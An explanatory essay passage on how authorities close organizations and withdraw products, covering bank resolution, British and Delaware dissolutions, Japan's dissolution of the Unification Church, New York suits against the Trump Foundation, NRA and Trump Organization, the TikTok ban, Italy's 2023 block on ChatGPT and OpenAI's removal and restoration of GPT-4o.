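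A bank can be in trouble for years before its capital falls to 2%, so the rule does not catch every weak bank early. In October 2020, when the state closed the Florida bank whose deposits United Fidelity took over, the FDIC acknowledged that the bank had been in financial difficulty since 2009.

### Living wills for the largest banks

In September 2008 regulators closed Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, and JPMorgan Chase took over its branches at no cost to the insurance fund. Regulators did not close Citigroup or Bank of America. The 165 banks that failed in 2008 and 2009 had about $540 billion in assets, according to the FDIC. Another 13, all subsidiaries of Citigroup or Bank of America, had $3.2 trillion and received government assistance instead. No other bank could have absorbed Citigroup or Bank of America overnight, and the panic after the investment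 bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September had just shown how far the damage from a large failure could spread.

Congress responded in 2010 by requiring the largest banks to write resolution plans, known as living wills. Each plan must show how the bank could go through bankruptcy without a rescue and without bringing down the financial system. The bank lists the operations that customers and markets cannot do without, then explains how these would keep their funding, staff and computer systems while the rest closes. In most plans, only the parent company would go bankrupt, and its subsidiaries would keep operating.

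Regulators can reject a bank's resolution plan and impose tougher rules until the bank fixes it. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight most important American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. The reviews make banks simplify their structures and set aside money in advance, which helps even if nobody uses the plans. But no American bank of that size has failed since, so the plans remain untested.

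The failures of 2023 tested the system on the next-largest banks. Five banks failed, with combined assets of $553 billion, slightly more than those of all the banks that failed in 2008 and 2009 together. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first resolution plan in December 2022, about three months before it failed. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next morning without a buyer. About nine tenths of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and many belonged to young companies that needed the money to pay their staff.

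That Sunday, regulators closed Signature Bank too, and the government used an emergency exception to the least-cost rule to protect every deposit at both banks. The FDIC ran Silicon Valley Bank as a temporary "bridge bank" until First Citizens bought most of it two weeks later. Officials did go through with the closures, since both banks lost their charters and the government did not rescue their shareholders. But officials had to promise customers more protection than the law ordinarily provides. Insurance covers only about 59% of domestic deposits across the banking system, so officials could face the same choice again.

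Credit Suisse, a much larger bank, was also in trouble that month. It had living wills, and the Swiss authorities had prepared a resolution. But they feared that a resolution would set off a wider crisis, so they arranged for UBS to buy the bank with government guarantees. Officials find it hard to choose an untried plan during a panic, especially when a willing buyer is available.

### British companies closed in the public interest

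Britain regularly uses a power much like American charter revocation. The Insolvency Service, a government agency, investigates companies, including solvent ones that are still trading. If it finds serious misconduct, such as fraud, scams or "sharp practice" (Bhopal 2016, *Insolvency Service Enforcement Outcomes*), the business secretary can ask a court to wind the company up. If the court agrees, an official receiver or liquidator takes over the company's affairs.

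The table shows how many companies the courts wound up in this way in every financial year from 2009/10 except 2016/17. It counts successful cases, not petitions.

| Year | Companies | Year | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009/10 | 267 | 2018/19 | 62 |
| 2010/11 | 194 | 2019/20 | 52 |
| 2011/12 | 365 | 2020/21 | 42 |
| 2012/13 | 167 | 2021/22 | 52 |
| 2013/14 | 169 | 2022/23 | 49 |
| 2014/15 | 103 | 2023/24 | 45 |
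| 2015/16 | 131 | 2024/25 | 41 |
| 2017/18 | 73 | 2025/26 | 52 |

Most of these figures come from official releases, including *Insolvency Service Enforcement Outcomes, 2019/20* (Bhopal and McDaid, 2020) and one from the Insolvency Service (2026). International Adviser and the law firm Stevens & Bolton reported the agency's totals for 2023/24 and 2024/25.

The high figure for 2011/12 includes 167 companies from just two investigations. In October 2016 a change in the law let the agency share its evidence with five more regulators and enforcement bodies. The Insolvency Service (2023) explains that sharing evidence sometimes works better than winding a company up, so the fall since 2016 may not mean officials have become more reluctant.

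The companies are usually small, and often the fraud is most of the business. The Insolvency Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes two firms that cold-called pensioners and offered to get them government grants for solar equipment. Customers paid more than £3.1 million, and the firms repeatedly failed to deliver. After 80 complaints and court judgments worth over £400,000, they had returned only £7,000. A court wound up one firm in October 2025, and the other went into liquidation.

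Eighteen other companies closed that year after investigations into "phoenixism", in which directors repeatedly abandon a company with its debts and start again. This is small-scale reincorporation, so the agency also pursues the directors and had 87 of them disqualified. The Insolvency Service's *Investigations and enforcement strategy 2026 to 2031* (2025) describes another group of targets, "corporate rescue" firms that arranged sham sales of struggling businesses so the owners could escape their debts and keep the assets.

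Few people other than their operators depend on companies like these. Their customers are often their victims, and closing the companies protects other pensioners they would have called.

### Companies dissolved for missing paperwork

Many American states follow the Model Business Corporation Act, a template written by lawyers, when a company fails to file a report or pay a tax. Once the company is 60 days late, the secretary of state can send it a notice. If it doesn't fix the problem within another 60 days, the state dissolves it without going to court. The owners can usually get the company reinstated by filing the missing papers and paying what they owe. Each state keeps its own register, so there is no single national count of these dissolutions.

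A registrar can close companies in bulk because this requires no judgment about how a company behaves. Britain's registrar recently removed 11,500 companies after the Insolvency Service identified about 41,000 suspected of links to organized crime. Many were dormant, and about 10,000 of the suspect companies gave the same flat as their address.

A harmful company also passes a paperwork test if its filings are in order. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Backpage, the classified-ad site, stayed in good standing in Delaware because it paid its $300 annual tax.

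### Backpage and the timing of dissolution

Federal authorities shut down Backpage's website in April 2018. The company behind it renewed its Delaware registration on 28 June, according to WHYY's *Delaware attorney general will seek to dissolve Backpage.com*. State officials said the shutdown of a company's website did not give them the power to withdraw its good standing, WHYY's *Backpage.com maintains ‘good standing’ as Delaware LLC* reported.

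Delaware's attorney general could already ask a court to dissolve a corporation, but not a limited liability company (LLC) such as Backpage. A law signed on 23 July extended this power to LLCs. The attorney general, Matt Denn, sued under it on 19 November, according to CSE Institute's *Delaware’s Attorney General Sues Under New Law to Shut Down LLCs* (2018).

Denn filed the suit in November 2018, which H2O wrongly gives as the date of the revocation. The court ruled on 11 June 2019, fourteen months after the site went offline. Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019) describes the judgment as negotiated, against a company that "has ceased to operate". Even then, the companies kept their certificates until 31 days after the end of the federal criminal case against them, at federal prosecutors' request. The dissolution stopped the owners from using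 those companies again, but federal authorities had already ended the harm.

Delaware's later cases followed a similar order. Mattera's *Capital Punishment* reports that Denn's successor, Kathy Jennings, moved to dissolve 15 entities over their involvement in crime. Several belonged to the political consultants Paul Manafort and Richard Gates, who had already pleaded guilty to federal charges. Another was the company that Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen had used for a hush-money payment.

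Dissolution sometimes comes earlier. Mattera and his colleagues found many cases in which state attorneys general forced obscure firms, such as home contractors and used-car dealers, out of business. Oregon dissolved a drywall company in 2011 as part of a settlement of racketeering and antitrust charges. North Dakota often banned misbehaving companies from other states, including a travelling asphalt paver, but rarely punished its own. Mattera's group left these cases out of its database of corporate penalties because they usually involved no fine, so attorneys general probably close more small firms than appear in published figures.

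In Britain the power covers both active companies and those that have already stopped trading, and the yearly totals do not separate them. Banks are the clearest examples of businesses closed while still running, since most serve customers until the day they close.

### What makes a closure routine

A fixed trigger and a duty to act make it harder for an official to delay, but neither is essential. British ministers have no numerical test for misconduct and no duty to ask for a winding-up order, yet they can ask for dozens a year because the companies are small and closing them does little harm to outsiders.

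Banks are better evidence than small companies about closing organizations that people rely on, because thousands of customers would suffer if a bank stopped operating. Regulators can still close a bank because a buyer takes over its accounts and insurance covers most people's savings. They struggled in 2008, when no buyer was big enough, and in 2023, when insurance did not cover most of the deposits.

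The FDIC also has a financial reason to close insolvent banks quickly, since its fund usually loses more the longer they stay open. Delaware, by contrast, earns income from chartering companies, which gives it an incentive not to dissolve them.

The comparison with banks is limited because regulators close banks for failing, not for harming people. A failing bank would probably have to stop operating soon anyway, and its owners have little left to defend. A profitable company that does harm, such as HSBC, can keep operating for decades and pay lawyers to resist closure.

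Small organizations usually have few customers, cheap lawyers and little political influence, so it is hard to tell which of these makes them easy to close. Lincoln Savings, a Californian savings and loan association, had political influence but was not very large. Its assets peaked at about $5.5 billion, close to United Fidelity's before adjusting for inflation but larger after. In 1987 examiners wanted the government to seize it. Its owner, Charles Keating, had raised large sums for five US senators, who met the regulators on his behalf. The regulators let Lincoln stay open until 1989, and its failure cost taxpayers about $3 billion.

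## Suits to dissolve political, charitable and religious organizations, 2016–2026

On 4 March 2026 the Tokyo High Court dissolved the Japanese branch of the Unification Church, a large and solvent religious group that had fought the case for more than two years. It had no successor ready to take over its work, as a buyer takes over a failed bank's accounts, and nobody outside the group needed one. The main obstacles to dissolving it were its members' constitutional rights and a government that had left it alone for decades.

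### How Japan came to act

The Unification Church, officially the Family Federation for World Peace and Unification, began in South Korea and became a religious corporation in Japan in 1964. According to the Tokyo High Court's decision, Japanese lawyers formed a national network in 1987 to fight "spiritual sales", in which followers pressed people to buy religious goods, and from 1994 courts ordered the church to pay damages for its followers' conduct.

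In February 2009 police searched a company whose salespeople, followers of the church, had stopped passers-by and bullied them into buying personal seals. A court fined the company and gave two followers suspended prison sentences. In response, the church instructed its local leaders in writing not to tell people that their ancestors' misdeeds required a donation, and not to accept gifts too large for a follower's means.

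On 8 July 2022 a gunman killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe. He reportedly told investigators that his mother had bankrupted herself by giving to the church, and that he had chosen Abe because he thought Abe was close to it. News reports put her donations at ¥100 million or more. Two months later Abe's governing party disclosed that 179 of its 379 members of parliament had dealt with the church.

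In October 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced an investigation of the Unification Church. He told parliament that civil wrongs could not justify dissolving a religious corporation, then reversed himself the next day. The education ministry, which supervises large religious groups, demanded reports from the church seven times, using a power no minister had used before. The church answered only in part, and a court later fined its president ¥100,000. On 13 October 2023 the ministry asked the Tokyo District Court to dissolve the church.

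By then courts had already been finding the church liable for 29 years. The killing drew national attention to the problem, and politicians who had dealt with the group had to explain themselves.

### What the ministry had to prove

Article 81 of Japan's Religious Corporations Act lets a court dissolve a religious corporation that has broken the law in a way that clearly and substantially harmed the public welfare. The church argued that only crimes counted as breaking the law. It had lost civil suits, but no court had convicted its leaders.

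The Supreme Court settled this in March 2025, in the side case about the president's fine. Its *Decision concerning whether an act that constitutes a tort under Article 709* (2025) held that a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages, also breaks the law for this purpose. The judges reasoned that a tort is by definition conduct the law condemns, and that the requirement of substantial public harm would screen out minor cases. They also rejected the argument that an executive must have committed the wrong personally.

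The ministry still had to show that the church was responsible for the harm its followers did. Itoigawa (2025) explains in *Japanese court wary of future harm from Unification Church* that the ministry had little evidence that senior figures had given instructions. So it collected 32 civil judgments and more than 1,000 out-of-court settlements and argued that followers in so many places would not have used such similar methods without an organization behind them. The church replied that it had changed and that complaints had fallen steeply since 2009. It also accused former followers of inventing their testimony.

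The district court ordered dissolution on 25 March 2025. It found more than ¥20 billion in harm over four decades and said that the church had never investigated why followers kept soliciting money illegally. The High Court agreed a year later. It found that unlawful solicitation had continued after the 2009 instructions, according to a statement by the cult-issues group of the United Church of Christ in Japan (2026), a Protestant body that has campaigned against the church since 1986.

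On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court's four justices unanimously upheld the dissolution in *Request for an Order to Dissolve a Religious Corporation* (2026). They stressed that the church had caused harm by setting its followers numerical targets for donations that they could not reach by acceptable means. The targets followed its founder's policy that Japanese believers should support other countries even at great strain to themselves. This reasoning could apply well beyond religion, because an organization can be responsible for widespread misconduct without telling anyone to break a rule if it demands results that people can only get by breaking one.

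### Religious freedom and the court's answer

The church's main constitutional objection was that dissolution violated its believers' freedom of religion and association. The Supreme Court replied that the order removed only the church's legal personality, so believers remained free to worship and the group could carry on as an unincorporated association. The justices admitted that selling places of worship would disrupt religious life, and said courts must therefore examine such orders carefully. But they called the disruption indirect, and judged dissolution "necessary and unavoidable" because the church had taken no effective steps to prevent further abuse.

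This is a test of proportionality, which asks whether a milder measure would have been enough. Parliament had created one in December 2022 by passing a law against improper solicitation of donations. The justices said that measures under this law would not be effective, but did not explain why. Introvigne, a sociologist who often defends new religious movements, calls the ruling "thinly reasoned" in *Japan's Supreme Court Confirms the Dissolution of the Unification Church*. He is right on this point, although the lower courts had examined the facts at much greater length. *Bitter Winter*, the religious-liberty magazine that published his article, also published an argument that dissolution should require a present danger that nothing else could prevent.

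Duval, a lawyer who specializes in religious freedom, goes further. She argues that the church committed no crime and that the state relied on suits by former members whose relatives had confined and "deprogrammed" them. Such confinement did happen, and Japanese courts awarded damages to one believer whose family had held him for more than twelve years. But Duval does not show how many of the 32 judgments depended on former members who had been confined, and confinement seems unlikely to explain more than 1,000 settlements.

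Her better argument is that the court's two main findings are hard to reconcile. The court ordered dissolution partly because followers would probably keep soliciting money improperly, yet it also relied on the fact that those followers could stay together under the same beliefs. The order takes away the group's buildings, staff, bank accounts and tax advantages. These make large-scale fundraising easier, but followers can ask one another for money without them.

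The church also complained that the High Court had decided its appeal without a public hearing. The Supreme Court held that the constitution did not require one, because a dissolution case protects the public interest and does not settle a dispute over the parties' own rights. This seems a weak reason to deny a public hearing in a case that took away many people's place of worship.

### Winding up the church

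The dissolution order took effect with the High Court's decision, more than three months before the Supreme Court ruled. About an hour after the decision, some twenty liquidators, assistants and security guards entered the Tokyo headquarters and told staff to stop work, The Asahi Shimbun reported in *Ex-Unification Church branches closed, followers left adrift* (2026). Others took control of about 280 sites around the country. The church lost its website, and young followers in its dormitories had to look for new housing.

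The High Court put the church's assets at ¥104 billion ($660 million). By April the liquidator, Hisashi Ito, had secured at least ¥40 billion in deposits, according to Jiji Press' *40 B. Yen Secured in Liquidation of Unification Church in Japan* (2026). He planned to end about 700 leases and sell about 200 properties, and he announced that about 900 of the church's roughly 1,400 employees would lose their jobs on 20 May. If the Supreme Court had ruled for the church in June, those employees would already have been gone for a month, just as Arthur Andersen's successful appeal came too late to save the firm.

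Victims can file claims until 20 May 2027. Ito's seventh report to the court (2026), dated 24 November, lists 411 claimants so far, after a publicity campaign that included newspaper and television advertisements costing about ¥450 million. The church's donation records are incomplete and many claimants have little evidence, so Ito has engaged about 400 lawyers to interview every claimant. He has not yet said how much anyone will receive. The total value of the claims is also still uncertain, because the ¥20 billion in harm that the district court found covers only what the ministry could document.

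Ito's report also describes small practical problems that no court ruling mentions. Electricity suppliers have refused to renew contracts for many of the buildings, and pipes in the north may freeze this winter. The government had to ask banks not to turn down buyers just because the church was the seller. Ito is also still working out who should take over the church's obligations to the cemeteries it was connected with, which cannot simply end even though few outsiders rely on the church.

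Any money left after the claims are paid may go to Tenchi Seikyo, a related religious corporation in Hokkaido that the church named to receive it. The lawyers' network fears that this money would pay for more illegal solicitation.

The believers have meanwhile reorganized. About 100,000 of them were worshipping at home or online in April, according to Jiji Press' *Unification Church Believers Eye New Organization for Continuation* (2026). Hernon (2026) reported in *Dissolved But Not Gone* that former executives had set up a successor under the old name, led by Masaichi Hori, a former head of the church in Japan. In August the South Korean journalist Kim (2026) found that the group was still guiding Japanese followers on donations. The order has not ended the activity that led to it, although a donation is not unlawful in itself and the new body has far fewer resources than the old one.

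### Japan's two earlier dissolutions

Japanese courts had dissolved only two other religious corporations for breaking the law. One was Aum Shinrikyo, a doomsday cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. A court ordered its dissolution that October, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in January 1996. The Supreme Court's *Decision upon the case where the dissolution order on the grounds provided* (1996) found that the leader and many senior members had organized the production of sarin for mass murder. In this case the court first described the effect of dissolution on believers as indirect, and it gave the Unification Church the same answer thirty years later.

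The second group, Myokakuji, charged people millions of yen for prayers after frightening them with talk of curses and evil spirits. Courts convicted eleven people, including the group's leaders, of fraud. The government asked for dissolution in December 1999 and a court ordered it in 2002. A spokesman for the group called the case "government oppression" and linked it to the campaign against Aum, according to WWRN's *Swindling spiritualists to be spirited away*.

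In both earlier cases, criminal investigations had already identified the people responsible, but for the Unification Church the ministry had to assemble its account of the organization from more than a thousand separate disputes. By contrast, the ministry made about 100 requests between 2012 and 2022 to dissolve religious corporations that had become inactive, according to *Dissolution Order of a Religious Organization Due to Legal Violations*. Officials found it much easier to close organizations that nobody would defend, as with companies that fail to file their papers.

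Dissolving Aum, the most dangerous of the three groups, did not end it either, and Japan needed continuing supervision as well. A successor, Aleph, attracted followers of the same teachings, and Japan passed a separate law in 1999 to keep such groups under observation. In March 2023, 27 years after the dissolution became final, a government commission imposed further restrictions on Aleph (Tokyo District Court judgment, 2024).

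### The Trump Foundation

New York's attorney general has brought the best-known recent American cases. The first, against the Donald J. Trump Foundation, met little resistance on dissolution. The foundation was a private charity with no employees, and Trump had announced in December 2016 that he would close it. The attorney general's office told him to wait until it finished investigating.

In June 2018 New York's attorney general, Barbara Underwood, sued to dissolve the Donald J. Trump Foundation and recover money from Trump. She alleged that he had used the foundation to settle his businesses' legal disputes and had let his presidential campaign decide how to spend donations raised at a televised event for military veterans. The foundation replied that it had given away about $19 million and that the case was political, citing hostile statements by Underwood's predecessor, Eric Schneiderman,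 who had begun the investigation.

Justice Saliann Scarpulla refused to dismiss the suit. She held that the allegations were serious enough to justify it, whatever Schneiderman thought of Trump. In December 2018 the two sides agreed to dissolve the foundation under her supervision. In November 2019 she ordered Trump to pay $2 million, which went to eight charities along with the foundation's remaining funds of about $1.8 million. She awarded less than the attorney general had asked for because the veterans' groups had eventually received their money.

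### Why the NRA kept its charter

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's best-known gun-rights group, has held a New York charter since 1871. In August 2020 Underwood's successor, Letitia James, sued to dissolve it. She alleged that its leaders had spent its money on private flights, family holidays and contracts for associates, costing it more than $64 million in three years.

The NRA first responded by trying to leave New York. In January 2021 it filed for bankruptcy in Texas, although it was solvent, and announced that it would reincorporate there. A federal bankruptcy judge dismissed the filing that May, finding that its real purpose was to gain an advantage over James and escape New York's regulation. The sugar refiners had moved to New Jersey more easily, partly because a business can usually sell its assets to a new company without permission, while a New York charity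 needs approval to transfer all its assets.

In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen dismissed James's request for dissolution before any trial. He assumed for that decision that her allegations were true, so he objected to the remedy, not her evidence. He reasoned that the alleged misconduct had mainly hurt the NRA, its members and its donors. James had not claimed that the NRA existed mainly to enrich its leaders or that it could no longer do lawful work for its members. Her other claims, which sought to remove the leaders and make them repay money, addressed the problem more directly. Cohen also thought that dissolution could interfere, at least indirectly, with the members' rights of free speech and assembly.

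Cohen held that dissolving the NRA required harm to the public, as Judge Finch had held in the sugar case of 1890. On the facts alleged, the NRA's members had been cheated, and dissolution would have punished them. David Cole, the legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union, had argued similarly in 2020 that the NRA had a right to exist and that the state should pursue the individuals who had misused its funds.

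The rest of the lawsuit went to trial. In February 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, who had led the NRA for three decades, had cost it $5.4 million, of which he had repaid about $1 million. The jury also found the NRA liable for mismanaging its charitable assets. Cohen barred LaPierre from the NRA's management for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor, partly because he worried about government intrusion into a group engaged in political speech. His final judgment, entered in December 2024, required the NRA to change its governance.

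The Japanese and New York judges reasoned about association in almost the same way, both describing the effect on members as indirect, but they reached opposite results on different facts. The Unification Church had raised its money through the harmful conduct and had already failed to correct itself after 2009. The NRA's lawful activities did not depend on its leaders' expenses, and nobody had yet tried replacing the leaders.

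### The Trump Organization's cancelled certificates

James sued Trump, two of his sons and several of their companies in September 2022 for giving banks and insurers inflated valuations of his property. She relied on section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, a law against repeated fraud that lets a court cancel a business certificate. The certificate is a filing that lets a business operate under a particular name, so cancelling it is not the same as revoking a charter.

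In September 2023 Justice Arthur Engoron found that the defendants had committed fraud. He cancelled the certificates and called for receivers to manage the "dissolution" of the companies that held them. At a hearing the next day, Trump's lawyers asked whether dissolution meant selling buildings or only supervising them, and Engoron was not ready to answer. An appeals judge suspended the cancellation in October.

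Trump's lawyers argued that the lenders had done their own checks, had been repaid with interest and did not regard themselves as victims. Engoron held that the law did not require a victim who had lost money. But the Associated Press reviewed nearly 150 reported cases under the law and found only about a dozen in which a court had shut a business down. It found no other large business that had faced closure without obvious victims and major losses.

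After the trial, in February 2024, Engoron withdrew the cancellation because he decided that a court-appointed monitor and a compliance director would be enough. He also ordered the defendants to pay about $364 million plus interest. In August 2025 an appeals court threw out that payment, by then worth about half a billion dollars, as an excessive fine, but left in place the finding of fraud and temporary limits on the Trumps' business roles in New York. The companies had stayed open throughout the case, which James appealed to the state's highest court in September 2025.

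### When officials sue their opponents

James gave the defendants in her two cases good reason to suspect her motives. While running for office in 2018, she called the NRA a "terrorist organization" and promised to take on Trump. One of the five appeals judges in the Trump case, David Friedman, concluded that her real aim was "political hygiene". Organizations have complained of political motives since at least 1683, when Charles II brought his action against the City of London, and Anthropic made the same complaint in 2026 in its dispute with the US government over Claude.

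Judges have mostly answered claims of political retaliation by looking at the evidence of misconduct. Cohen dismissed the NRA's claim because the record showed serious grounds for investigating it, and Scarpulla had earlier treated the Trump Foundation's claim the same way. This approach prevents a guilty organization from escaping merely because its accuser dislikes it. It does less to protect against selective enforcement, in which an official pursues real misconduct by opponents and overlooks the same misconduct by friends. To detect that, a court would have to compare the case with ones the official never brought, which is why a count of past cases like the Associated Press's is useful.

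The Unification Church does not fit the usual pattern, because it had been an ally of Japan's governing party. Its lawyers blamed public opinion, and the Family Federation has published their argument that a hostile social climate led the judges to decide the outcome in advance. The climate was hostile, and it explains why the ministry acted in 2022, but courts had been ruling against the church since 1994. The alliance may be a better example of selective enforcement than the suit, since for years it gave politicians a reason not to look closely at the group.

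An official who sues may also face retaliation. In September 2025 Trump, president again, publicly urged the Justice Department to prosecute James. The next month federal prosecutors charged her with mortgage fraud. A judge dismissed the case in November because the prosecutor who obtained the indictment had been unlawfully appointed. An attorney general who declines to sue runs much less risk. Lungren rejected the Unocal petition in four sentences and never had to give his reasons, whereas James had to defend her motives in court.

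## Attempts to withdraw TikTok, ChatGPT in Italy and GPT-4o, 2020–2026

On Friday 17 January 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that effectively banned the video app TikTok, which about 170 million people used in the United States. The app stopped working there on Saturday night but was back by Sunday afternoon, and the government never enforced the ban.

Withdrawing software is much quicker than dissolving an organization because nobody has to sell property or pay creditors first. But people still lose a product they were using, and they may be able to get it back. Italy issued an order against ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o in 2025. Both products were in daily use, and both returned, though for different reasons.

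### The American law against TikTok

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China, where the law can require it to help the government's intelligence work. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) recounts the earlier attempts to deal with this. In August 2020 President Trump used emergency economic powers to prohibit transactions with ByteDance, and he separately ordered the company to sell TikTok's American business. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect because the prohibitions went beyond those powers. The Biden administration spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating over security measures instead, but officials decided that ByteDance's offer was not good enough.

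Congress supplied the missing authority in April 2024 in part of *Public Law 118-50*, which also covered fentanyl and Ukraine. In *House Report 118-417*, legislators warned that a hostile country could use an app like TikTok to collect data on Americans, spy on them and spread propaganda.

The law targets TikTok's suppliers by forbidding app stores and hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States. The law firm Pillsbury, writing about the bill, put the maximum penalty at $5,000 per American user, or $750 billion for an app with 150 million of them. The ban would start on 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold the American business first. The president could postpone it once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress.

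TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The government did not dispute that a sale within the deadline was commercially impossible, so the justices treated the law as an effective ban. They acknowledged that it would burden the speech of 170 million people, who uploaded more than 5.5 billion videos in 2023. They still upheld it unanimously, because they found that preventing China from collecting those people's data justified the burden.

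### A year of decisions not to enforce it

The ban was due to begin on Sunday, the last full day of Joe Biden's presidency. His administration had defended the law in court but announced that it would leave enforcement to Trump. TikTok said this was too vague to reassure its suppliers and suspended its service. That Sunday, Trump promised to delay the ban and protect the suppliers from penalties, and TikTok restored its service. Apple and Google waited until 13 February to put the app back in their stores.

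Trump signed the first delay on the day he took office. In the order, which the Federal Register published as *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (2025), he complained of the law's "unfortunate timing". He wanted to review the intelligence on TikTok and negotiate a solution without the "abrupt shutdown" of a platform that millions of people used. Four more delays followed, as the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14352* (2025) records:

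| Order signed | No enforcement until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The delays went well beyond the single 90-day postponement that Congress had allowed, and the first order lacked the certification that a postponement required. Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law and to write to each supplier saying that it had not broken the law and owed nothing. Apple, Google and TikTok's hosting companies then relied on those letters to carry the app, although the theoretical penalty for 170 million users was $850 billion.

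By September the official reasons included people's dependence on the app. In the last order Trump found that many creators relied on TikTok "for their livelihood" and that many businesses relied on it for advertising.

The law had settled who could order a shutdown, and TikTok's night offline had shown that one was technically easy. But the court ruling upholding the law did not make anyone enforce it. Congress had given that power only to the attorney general, much as most states leave charter revocation to a single office, and Trump's orders warned states and private parties not to try enforcing the law themselves. Unlike those state officials, this attorney general took instructions from a president who wanted to save the app. Unocal's opponents had faced the same difficulty in California, but they were asking an official to use a discretionary power, whereas Congress had already decided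 that the TikTok ban should take effect.

Dependence on TikTok was probably only part of the explanation. Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020, when it was already popular, and by the end of 2024 he was crediting it with helping him win young voters. But Biden had no such reason to be grateful to TikTok, and he did not want to be the president who shut it down either.

A government can ban an app even when it has many users, as India did with TikTok. India banned the app in June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, when it had about 200 million Indian users. The Indian government confirmed in August 2025 that the ban was still in force. TikTok's users in India also included creators and small businesses, but the government was in open conflict with China, where the app came from, and the ban was popular.

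### The sale that replaced the ban

TikTok closed a deal on 22 January 2026, a day before the last delay ran out, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). A new American joint venture took over the app. An internal memo that TechInformed describes gives the ownership:

- 50% belongs to a group of new investors, including 15% each for the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX;
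- 30.1% belongs to affiliates of existing ByteDance investors;
- 19.9% belongs to ByteDance itself.

Under Trump's September order, the venture controls content moderation and the recommendation algorithm, and keeps Americans' sensitive data with an American cloud company. The order also requires outside "trusted security partners" to retrain and monitor the algorithm. These safeguards address the fears in the House report fairly directly, but whether they satisfy the law is harder to judge. The law forbids any continuing cooperation with ByteDance over the algorithm, and ByteDance's businesses kept the app's advertising and online shopping. But the law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, so Trump, who had declined to enforce the ban, also decided that it was no longer needed.

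The law had some effect. ByteDance had resisted a sale since 2020 and gave up control of the American app only under threat of closure. California's 30-day notice to companies works similarly, because a company that fixes the fault avoids the lawsuit. The threat to TikTok was weaker after the first delay, and ByteDance had a year longer to bargain than Congress intended. The app kept its audience. When the deal closed, TikTok claimed 200 million American users and 7.5 million businesses, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026).

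### Italy's order against ChatGPT

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against it. On 20 March 2023, a fault exposed some users' conversations and payment details. The Garante opened an urgent investigation on its own initiative and issued Decision No. 112 on 30 March (Liguori and Foco, 2023). It found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and it objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages. The order blocking ChatGPT took immediate effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DPA order blocking OpenAI ChatGPT*. The Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog puts short-term block on ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Italy was the first European country to block the chatbot.

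Strictly, the Garante had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer someone without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked Italian visitors the next day. It refunded people in Italy who had bought a subscription in March. Ignoring the order could have led to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

The two sides met within a week. On 11 April the Garante set its conditions, and in *ChatGPT* (2023), its press release the next day, gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet them. OpenAI had to:

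- explain to users and non-users how it used their data;
- let both groups object to the use of their data for training, and ask it to correct or delete false information about them;
- base its training on consent or on a "legitimate interest" in using the data, instead of on its contract with users;
- ask users to confirm their age, and plan a stronger check for later.

OpenAI made the changes that were due and restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking access there. It did not have to retrain or delete a model, which made the conditions easy to meet but left in the model data that the Garante thought OpenAI had collected unlawfully.

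### Why OpenAI obeyed

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. But the Garante is independent of the government, so ministers could not suspend the order as Trump suspended the TikTok ban. Its officials also did not need the votes of people who missed the chatbot.

OpenAI had more to lose by defying the Garante than by complying. Italy was one market among many, the rest of Europe was watching, and the order left OpenAI a way to restore the service. People in Italy could also manage without ChatGPT for a month. Microsoft's Bing offered a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, and anyone willing to disguise their location with software could still reach ChatGPT. Few firms had yet built their work around a product released the previous November.

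The Garante had used the same power in February 2023 against Replika, an app that offers users a "virtual friend" (Data Protection Report, 2023). With ChatGPT, it applied a familiar procedure to a much better-known company. The Italian case is good evidence that a regulator will stop a popular AI service, and that a large developer will comply, when the stop is early and temporary. It is weaker evidence about a permanent ban, or about a service people have used at work for years. The EU's AI Act has since given the European Commission its own power to restrict some models.

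### How OpenAI removed and restored GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, which then had about 700 million weekly users. Old conversations reopened in the closest version of GPT-5. The software developer Willison noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that there was no notice period. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that connects a model to other software.

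Users protested on Reddit and X, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed it again.

No regulator or court had asked for this. OpenAI reversed itself as people were cancelling subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025), and it restored the model only for paying customers. Most of ChatGPT's users had free accounts and did not get it back. The reversal was easy because the model was still running for developers. A company that had deleted its only copy of the weights could not have restored the model so quickly.

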